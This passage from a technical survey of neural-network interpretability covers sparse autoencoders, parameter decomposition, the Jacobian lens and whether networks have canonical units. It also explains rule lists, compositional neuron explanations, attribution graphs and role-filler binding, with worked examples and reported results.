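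With the same number of active units, the decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did. Part of this advantage came from training it to match the model's final output, whereas the transcoders were trained to match each layer. When both were trained for the same goal, the decomposition was no longer consistently better, although it did better on tests that differed from its training. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

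Some pieces still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the activations pointed along the read direction and another when they pointed the opposite way. Single neurons were poor units for the same reason.

### Features with more than one dimension

A latent has one direction and one strength, which may be too simple for some properties. Days of the week, for example, form a cycle. A network could represent them as seven points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. An autoencoder might give each day its own latent, and an explanation built from those latents would omit the order of the days.

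One remedy is to treat two directions as a single unit. The autoencoder still learns from a layer's activations, but the penalty for the pair is √(*a*<sub>1</sub>² + *a*<sub>2</sub>²) instead of |*a*<sub>1</sub>| + |*a*<sub>2</sub>|. On a circle of radius 1, the first penalty is 1 everywhere, while the second varies between 1 and about 1.41, so some days are penalised more than others for no good reason. However, someone has to decide which directions belong together, or devise a method for deciding.

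A network could also represent a quantity, such as the number of characters in a line, along a curve through many dimensions. An autoencoder might cover the curve with overlapping latents, each active for a range of lengths. A reader would then see several units for what the network represents as one quantity.

Parameter decomposition can handle mechanisms with several dimensions by grouping pieces that work together. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it has recovered such mechanisms in toy models where researchers knew the right answer. In the language model, they rarely grouped the pieces because most made sense individually.

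### Recurring patterns of activity

Wu and colleagues take their unit, the "chunk", from the psychology of memory. They suggest that people make sense of large amounts of sensory input by recognising recurring patterns, and that an analyst can do the same with a network's activity. They define a chunk as a recurring pattern across a group of neurons, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim use the word in two other senses. The approach first appeared in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025).

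To find the chunk for "cheese" in LLaMA-3, the researchers record the activations at each occurrence of the word and average them. They keep the neurons whose activations always stay close to this average. New activations count as "cheese" if these neurons are close enough to their average values. The researchers try forty definitions of "close" and choose the one that best separates "cheese" from other words in the training text. The method has no sparsity penalty, so a chunk can involve many neurons.

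Overall, these chunks detected words such as "cheese" and "cheesecake" better than the most relevant latents of a sparse autoencoder did. The chunks had an advantage, since the researchers built each one for a particular word, while the autoencoder learned without labels. Setting a chunk's neurons to their average values for "cheese" also made LLaMA-3 more likely to write about cheese, and setting them to zero could make it avoid the word.

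This version still requires someone to choose the word or concept in advance, much as TCAV does. Another version learns a dictionary without labels. For LLaMA-3, Wu and colleagues used 2,000 patterns and text from Jane Austen's *Emma*, and minimised

−(1/*M*) Σ<sub>*m*</sub> max<sub>*k*</sub> cos(*D<sub>k</sub>*, *x<sub>m</sub>*)

Here *M* is the number of recorded sets of activations, *x<sub>m</sub>* is one of them, and *D<sub>k</sub>* is a pattern in the dictionary. The cosine is 1 if *x<sub>m</sub>* and *D<sub>k</sub>* point in the same direction. Only the best match counts, so the method describes each set of activations by one whole pattern. This dictionary therefore needs a separate pattern for each combination of features, whereas a sparse autoencoder can describe a new combination of familiar features by adding up several latents.

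### Words a model is ready to say

Some of the best evidence that internal units affect behaviour comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied Anthropic's Claude models and looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They call their method the Jacobian lens. It doesn't train a dictionary but calculates the directions from the model itself:

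*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*

The derivative measures how a small change in the activations *h* at one layer affects the activations *h*<sub>final</sub> at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts to remove effects specific to any one context. Multiplying this average, *J*, by the matrix that converts final activations into word scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers impose sparsity only when they describe a particular set of activations, usually with at most 25 of these directions.

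In one example, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations alone, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the intended new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It was less reliable when they applied the same swap to different kinds of question, such as those about a country's capital, language or continent. It worked in 76 of those 192 cases, or 101 when they doubled its strength.

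Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activations. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it, then split the average into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the relevant word directions at their original values. This suggests that a unit's share of the variance is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

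Word directions come with names, so they don't need automated descriptions, but the basic method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. They account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations at any layer. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage and broke the lines at about the right width, which requires keeping track of their length. No numbers appeared among the leading word directions, and a swap that replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the line length available in both tasks, but the word directions didn't capture it when the model was only wrapping text.

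## Whether a network has one correct set of units

Sparse autoencoders, parameter decomposition and the Jacobian lens divide the same network into different units. The network may have one correct set of units, which each method approximates more or less well. If so, researchers have to discover the units, and a method that finds different ones is wrong. There may instead be many equally good ways to divide a network, just as geographers can divide a country by climate, language or river basin. The choice would then depend on the explanation's purpose and audience, so an engineer and a doctor could use different units and both be right.

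*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set leaves out no feature, and an atomic unit doesn't divide into smaller ones. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find canonical units. Feature splitting was an early reason for doubt. In one model, a small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

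### Moving latents between dictionaries

Feature splitting suggests that a larger dictionary describes the same information in finer detail. Leask and colleagues tested whether it also captures information that a smaller one misses. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They copied latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching, and measured the reconstruction error.

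- If the error falls, the smaller dictionary lacked the information, and the added latent is a "novel" latent.
- If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the information and now counts it twice. The added latent is a "reconstruction" latent, which can take the place of similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

There are too many combinations to test, so the researchers classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They chose a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so the boundary between novel latents and the rest is partly a matter of judgement.

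Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, error rose by 0.59 in the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 in the larger one. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information about the phrase.

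The researchers increased the number of latents from 768 to 12,288 in stages, first adding the novel latents and then swapping in the reconstruction latents. Both steps reduced the error on average. The error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 overall and was still falling between the two largest dictionaries, so none of the eight was complete.

### Colours and shapes

Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger one had merged them. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one could have nine, one for each combination.

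Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles. The network represents a blue square by their sum, which has a length of √2, or about 1.41.

| | Six basic latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active for a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Activations | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2*λ* | 1.41*λ* |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct the blue square exactly, but the nine combined latents receive a smaller penalty. An autoencoder with room for nine latents will therefore tend to learn the combinations, even though they add no information. An explanation that uses them has no unit for the color that blue squares and blue circles share.

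The direction for "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". At a threshold of 0.7, stitching would class it as a reconstruction latent with two counterparts, the pattern the researchers found in GPT-2.

### Autoencoders trained on another autoencoder

If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to split those combinations into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the network's activations. It described each direction using about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for "Einstein" split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The direction for "Rugby" split into sports, Ireland and words beginning with R, among others.

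To test these descriptions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the meta-latents for one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, which suggests that large dictionaries build on the contents of small ones.

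However, the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the unexplained variance might be specific to Einstein. The researchers decomposed only the dictionary and did not test whether GPT-2 itself uses "scientist" and "Germany" when it processes the name.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives canonical units and advise researchers to try several sizes for their task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

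### Different random seeds

An autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a "seed". If training discovers the network's true units, two runs that differ only in their seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

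Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 latents were shared between the two runs. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in a single run. Some of the latents found in only one run had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other run was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features a model uses.

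A larger experiment had more favourable results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Type of autoencoder | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
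|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the *k* largest activations | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Keeps the *k* largest activations | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learns a threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a looser and a stricter measure of agreement, because a latent with a close neighbour in another dictionary may still fail the stricter test, which requires a match in both directions.

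The unstable latents were active for 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the difference in frequency, but this still worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

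Some of the disagreement may come from features with more than one dimension. A mapmaker can locate any point on a flat map with north and east axes or with north-east and south-east axes, and neither pair is more correct. Two autoencoders can likewise learn different directions within the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one run occupied much the same space as those of another. They also made artificial data from 80 separate directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

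In such cases the reproducible unit is the plane, so a network could have one correct set of units even though its autoencoders learn different directions. The researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable latent. Stability also doesn't prove that a latent is atomic, because every run may learn "blue square" if the sparsity penalty favours it.

### Comparison with random directions

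Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents recurred across seeds, but automated descriptions of them could still score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used trained models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder directions at theirs. A "soft-frozen" version could move its decoder directions only while their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at or above 0.8.

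| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Because these gaps are small, a good score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a network's real features. But the best baseline, the soft-frozen one, was only partly random. Within its limit, a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can move until its similarity to that feature is 0.6. The stricter versions did worse on some tests. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of latents had description scores above 0.7.

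Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic data with a known correct set of units. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them to make each example. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps the *k* largest activations for each example, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none.

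Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that a network has no canonical units, because autoencoders can fail to find them even when they exist. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment of autoencoders themselves.

### Five requirements for a set of units

Zhang and Wang, who argue that tokens are poor units for language, also ask what a good set of units would look like. They set five requirements:

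- **Non-redundancy:** no two units stand for the same concept.
- **Completeness:** every concept has a unit.
- **Monosemanticity:** no unit stands for several unrelated concepts.
- **No dead units:** every unit is active for some inputs.
- **Sparsity:** only a few units are active for any one input.

The first four follow from the ideal of matching units and concepts one to one, and the fifth follows from the limit on how many terms a person can use at once.

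The requirements do not include uniqueness. Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail. A dictionary with a latent for "maths" and another with latents for "algebra" and "geometry" could each meet the requirements at its own level. The requirements can help identify a bad dictionary, but they don't determine how fine the units should be.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders, with particular attention to dominant latents, which account for a large share of the total activation on an input. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often contributed a median of 7.8% of the activation per input. A flaw in one of these ten affects far more explanations than a flaw in a rare latent.

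In a test of latents' descriptions, a language model ranked three passages that activated a latent weakly, moderately and strongly, using only that latent's description. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven designs showed no significant effect, but the model did worse on the dominant latents for 65.2% of the autoencoders. The dominant quarter also had a median of 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average for the whole dictionary.

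### Units that are useful without being unique

One reply is that units can be useful without being unique. A team that wants to detect harmful requests, for example, can judge a dictionary by how many it helps them find. Joshi and colleagues object to this pragmatic view because success on one dataset may not carry over to another. They cite evidence that classifiers built on autoencoder latents fail when the data changes.

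Whether a network has one correct set of units can be treated as a problem of identification, meaning how far the evidence narrows down the possible explanations. An autoencoder without a sparsity penalty could blend its latents for "speech" and "music" and still reconstruct the activations equally well, because the decoder could separate them again. Sparsity rules out many such blends, but different sparse dictionaries can still fit about equally well, in which case the evidence supports a group of explanations instead of a single one.

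How much it matters whether a network has one correct set of units depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues argue that sorting inputs into two classes can still work after any reversible linear mixing of the units, because a straight boundary remains straight. Steering a model towards a concept requires separating the group of directions for that concept from the rest, and editing one item of knowledge requires identifying the individual units. It is therefore reasonable to accept a useful but non-unique set of units for classification, but risky to rely on one for editing.

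Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, agree that autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition, writing that "as mechanisms, they are underdetermined". They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and designing interventions for which rival hypotheses predict different results. Their example is an experiment on mice preparing to move. Activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement, which was consistent with the two sides working separately or supporting each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. This suggested that either side could maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other.

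A similar test could compare the six basic latents with the nine combined ones. If later layers use colour separately from shape, replacing "blue" with "red" should have the same effect for squares, circles and triangles. If they respond specifically to blue squares, the effect should depend on the shape.

Causal tests can also leave the choice of units open. Zhang and Wang describe two latents from one Pythia dictionary that rarely fired together. One fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on the output, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. The latents count as two units if units are defined by what triggers them, but as one if they are defined by their effects.

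### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best current case for a single correct set. They assume that a model's representation of a text *x* is a sum of directions *a<sub>i</sub>*:

*f*(*x*) = *z*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)*a*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z<sub>M</sub>*(*x*)*a<sub>M</sub>*

Each *z<sub>i</sub>* measures how strongly feature *i* is present, and at most *K* of the *M* features are present in any text. The directions must also be distinct enough that the features can be recovered from the sum. Peng and colleagues prove that, under one further condition, no other dictionary of this kind can describe every text exactly with fewer than *K* active features. A dictionary with fewer than *M* entries needs at least 2*K* active features for some texts. Any dictionary with the same *M* and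 *K* has the same entries, though their order may differ.

The theorem also requires every combination of *K* features to occur, at sufficiently varied strengths. The colours and shapes violate this condition because nothing is both blue and red, so nine combined latents can describe them with one active latent instead of two. If colours could mix and vary in strength independently of shapes, a single "blue square" latent would no longer be enough. Language also excludes some combinations, since a token can't be both a verb and a full stop, so the theorem may not fully apply to a real model.

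Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still approximately find the most common ones if it has the right sparsity. Larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. The researchers tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search.

About 70% of the latents in dictionaries with about 4,000 latents had matches in dictionaries of all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data varies most, the shared percentage was usually zero and never above 15%. Some broad features that disappeared as dictionaries grew came back in still larger ones, alongside the specific features that had replaced them.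 Peng and colleagues conclude that this splitting of broad features into specific ones can be a temporary effect of limited dictionary size.

The results are encouraging for common features, the same kind that autoencoders recovered in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. But 30% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries had no match in at least one of the larger ones. The results also come from embedding models, which may differ from models that generate text.

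Rare features could show whether a network has canonical units. If it does, dictionaries trained with different seeds, sizes and texts should come to agree on rare features as well as common ones, until larger dictionaries find nothing new. The shared units should also not split into smaller ones, and they should predict the results of interventions better than rival units do. Evidence against canonical units would be two dictionaries of the same size and sparsity that describe a model's activations exactly and pass the same causal tests, but contain different units. Peng and colleagues' theorem rules out such a pair under its conditions, so finding one would show that the model doesn't meet them. Current dictionaries are too inaccurate for this test. Even the most accurate ones in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison left about 10% of the variance unexplained.

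## How units are combined into rules, hierarchies and circuits

An explanation of a model has to describe how its units are arranged as well as what they are, because the same units can have different effects in different arrangements. For example, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words but mean different things. Compositionality is the property that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement.

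Some explanations simply add up their units, in any order. For example, doctors use the CHADS<sub>2</sub> score to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The score is the sum of one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for a previous stroke or similar event.

Other structures add information to such a list. Rules give the conditions under which a unit matters. Hierarchies show which units belong together and when they combine. Circuits show which units affect which others, and roles give each unit's position.

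### Rule lists and decision sets

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, developed an alternative to CHADS<sub>2</sub> in the form of a rule list. They illustrate the form with a list that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic:

| Rule | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| If male and adult | 21% |
| Otherwise, if in third class | 44% |
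| Otherwise, if in first class | 96% |
| Otherwise | 88% |

A reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. A man in first class has a predicted chance of 21%, because the rule for adult men comes before the rule for first class. The first-class rule's 96% therefore applies only to women and children, although the rule doesn't mention them. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) notes that interpreting a rule in such a list requires understanding all the rules before it.

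The percentages depend on the order too. Letham and colleagues estimate each one only from cases that no earlier rule covers. If a rule applies to ten of these remaining passengers and eight survived, the estimate is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. Adding 1 to the survivors and 2 to the total keeps estimates for small groups away from 0% and 100%.

To learn a list, their program first collects short conditions that apply to enough cases. It then moves, adds and removes rules at random, favouring lists that fit the data and have about as many rules and conditions as the researcher expects. To predict stroke, it used data on 12,586 patients and 4,148 possible factors. Its list was more accurate than CHADS<sub>2</sub> and, in the researchers' judgement, just as interpretable. They acknowledge that the Titanic list may be one of many good lists, so rules, like units, can lack a single correct form.

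Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, proposed removing the order. A decision set consists of independent if-then rules, so a reader can understand each one without the others. The rules about aliens in Narayanan and colleagues' experiments took this form. As a decision set, the Titanic list would begin:

- If male and adult, 21%.
- If female and in third class, 44%.
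- If a child and in third class, 44%.

The full decision set needs nine rules, because each of the four classes (counting the crew as one) needs one rule for females and one for children. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) measures a rule set's complexity by adding up the lengths of its rules. By this measure, the decision set has a complexity of 18, while the ordered list contains only four conditions. Defining "woman or child" as a single unit would reduce the set to five rules and ten conditions, plus the definition.

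Independent rules can also overlap. A girl in third class satisfies two of the rules above, which happen to agree, but rules learned from data may conflict. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) finds that most methods described as learning unordered rules have a hidden order. A reader then has to check every higher-ranked rule before applying one, which becomes impractical in a large set. The paper proposes a method without such an order and reports that it predicts better than existing rule lists and rule sets.

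### Logical formulas for neurons

Logic can also describe parts of a network. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, look for a combination of named concepts that matches when a neuron is active. For an image network, the search works as follows:

1. The researchers run labelled images through the network and mark every position where the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold.
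2. They compare these positions with the positions labelled with each concept, such as "bed".
3. They keep the best-matching concepts and extend each with another concept, using AND, OR or NOT.
4. They again keep the best formulas and repeat until they reach a length chosen in advance.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = positions where the neuron is active and the formula is true / positions where at least one of these holds

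Suppose a neuron is active at 100 positions. The table shows how three formulas might score.

| Formula | Positions where it is true | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 120 | 60 | 60/160 = 0.38 |
| bed OR sofa | 160 | 80 | 80/180 = 0.44 |
| (bed OR sofa) AND NOT cushion | 100 | 76 | 76/124 = 0.61 |

The last formula describes the neuron much better than "bed" alone. But a higher score does not by itself justify the extra length, since the search can always add a redundant term to a shorter formula and score at least as well.

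Keeping only the best formulas at each step can also miss the best one overall. "Cushion" would score badly alone, and a search might drop it before finding that excluding it helps. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this by splitting the IoU into simpler counts. The method requires connectives that can't make a formula true where both parts are false, such as OR, AND and AND NOT.

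Mu and Andreas found that many neurons in image classifiers responded to abstract but coherent visual concepts, while others detected several unrelated things. An OR formula such as "cat face OR car front" can describe such a polysemantic neuron accurately, but the two concepts remain separate. In networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, neurons often picked up superficial word patterns from biased training data. Neurons with interpretable visual concepts tended to be associated with better performance, while neurons that detected these word patterns tended to be associated with worse performance. Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to construct simple "copy-paste" changes to inputs that altered the model's behaviour predictably.

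However, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating whether the formulas are grounded in the model. Even with an IoU of 0.61, the neuron and the formula disagree at many positions. For images, according to *CoSy* (2024), the method also requires labels for regions within each picture and applies mainly to convolutional neurons, which scan an image for a pattern.

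### Phrases built from words

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) describes how a network combines the parts of a single input, whereas a formula describes one neuron across many inputs. The paper's method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), scores individual words and then joins neighbouring words into phrases.

Their illustration is "not very good". The scores below are invented, with positive numbers for favourable sentiment.

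| Step | Scores |
|---|---|
| Words | "not" −0.5, "very" +0.3, "good" +2.0 |
| First phrase | "very good" +3.0 |
| Whole phrase | "not very good" −2.0 |

The three word scores add up to +1.8, which suggests praise. The hierarchy shows that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" then reverses the result.

To score a phrase, ACD splits the network's calculation at every layer into a part *β*, which it credits to the phrase, and a part *γ*, which covers everything else. The two always add up to the actual value. For a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the split is

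*β*<sub>new</sub> = ReLU(*β*)

*γ*<sub>new</sub> = ReLU(*β* + *γ*) − ReLU(*β*)

If *β* is 2 and *γ* is −3, their sum is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0. ACD still gives the phrase a contribution of 2, even though the other words cancelled it out, and gives the rest of the input a contribution of −2.

A twenty-word sentence contains 210 continuous phrases, too many to display. ACD starts with the highest-scoring words and tries adding one neighbouring word at a time. It ranks the longer phrases by how much the added word raises the score, which is one of several ways to measure an interaction, and continues until it has included the whole sentence. Because ACD joins only neighbours, it can't pair "not" with a distant "good" without including every word between them. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a related method, HEDGE, that works from the top down.

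Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, describes a film review in which the network correctly treated "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a phrase about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary" as negative, but wrongly treated the two phrases together as positive. A list of word scores would not show where this mistake occurred. Murdoch also reports that the underlying scores identified both positive and negative uses of negation, which earlier methods had not done.

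*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes a test in which eleven people saw explanations from two networks, one with some of its weights scrambled, and had to pick the more accurate network. For a network that classified everyday photographs, scrambling 0.8% of the weights had reduced accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%. On these photographs, people did better than chance only with ACD. The study was small, and recognising a damaged network is easier than predicting what a working one will do.

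### Attribution graphs

ACD groups parts of the input but doesn't show the intermediate concepts a network forms. An attribution graph does this by linking features inside the network. For the earlier question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, a graph might connect the word "webs" to latents for spiders, and those to the answer "8". Researchers can build one in five steps:

1. They replace the network's MLPs with transcoders.
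2. They run the question through the network and make each active latent a node. The input tokens and possible answers are also nodes.
3. They add error nodes for the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation. With these included, the calculation matches the original network on this question.
4. They draw links between nodes and remove those with little effect on the answer.
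5. They group nodes that seem to do the same job, such as several latents for spiders, and name the group.

To calculate the links, researchers keep the network's attention patterns fixed. Attention moves information between tokens, and fixing its patterns (along with the scaling the network applies to its activations) makes the effects of latents on one another add up. The strength of a link is then

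*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *a<sub>s</sub>* × *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>

Here *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of the source latent, and *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> measures how strongly its output feeds into the target. Suppose a spider latent receives 3 units of input from latents for webs, 1 from latents for animals and 1 from an error node. The web and animal latents account for 80% of its input. The graph doesn't show what produced the rest, because no links lead into an error node.

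Small gaps can compound over several steps. If error nodes supplied a fifth of the input at each of three steps, and all the effects had the same sign, the graph would trace only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the answer's score back to the question.

Published reconstruction errors roughly indicate how serious the gaps are, but they don't measure how much of a particular answer a graph covers. In the GPT-4 test that Bushnaq and colleagues cite, reconstructing a single layer introduced enough error to make the model much worse, so an error node might contain the step an analyst is looking for.

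Grouping latents by hand makes a graph readable, but the groups depend on the analyst's judgement. One analyst might put "spider" and "insect" latents together, while another keeps them apart because the animals have different numbers of legs. The graph also leaves out why the network moved information from one token to another, because the attention patterns are held fixed.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution graphs with ordinary transcoders. A transcoder has to match the MLP it replaces, so it can't capture a regularity that spans several MLPs. An attribution graph only has to match the output of the whole network, so it can capture such regularities, but its nodes need not correspond to any particular component. A claim about one component therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the network's layers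 add their outputs into a shared stream.

### Roles and fillers

A graph with nodes for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" still has to show who chases whom. If a network only added the directions for the three words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would give the same sum. The binding problem is how a network can connect each item, called a filler, with its position, called a role.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test whether networks solve it by multiplying fillers and roles. Their formula is

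*E* = *W*(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>* ⊗ *r<sub>i</sub>*) + *b*

Each *f<sub>i</sub>* is the list of numbers for a filler and *r<sub>i</sub>* the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. *W* and *b* convert the sum into the form the network uses. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give:

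| Sentence | Plain sum | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

The products preserve the difference that the plain sum loses. They also require fewer parts. With 1,000 nouns and 20 roles, a dictionary with a separate unit for each pair would need 20,000 units, while binding needs only 1,020 lists of numbers.

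McCoy and colleagues trained the formula to imitate a network's internal representations, replaced the originals with the imitations and checked whether the network still gave correct answers. In ten networks trained to reverse lists of letters, at least 99.98% of the outputs remained correct when the roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends. Giving every letter the same role worked badly, as did using 729 roles based on neighbouring letters. The successful version had only 21 roles, so the result doesn't depend simply on having more numbers to adjust.

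They then studied GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model with publicly available weights, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They replaced the representations of every input token that varied between questions, at all 25 layers. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original model's. This doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because GPT-OSS answered only 76% of the logic problems correctly, and an imitation could reach a similar score while failing on different problems.

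Editing the representations provides stronger evidence. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the intended change occurred in 90.3% of cases on average.

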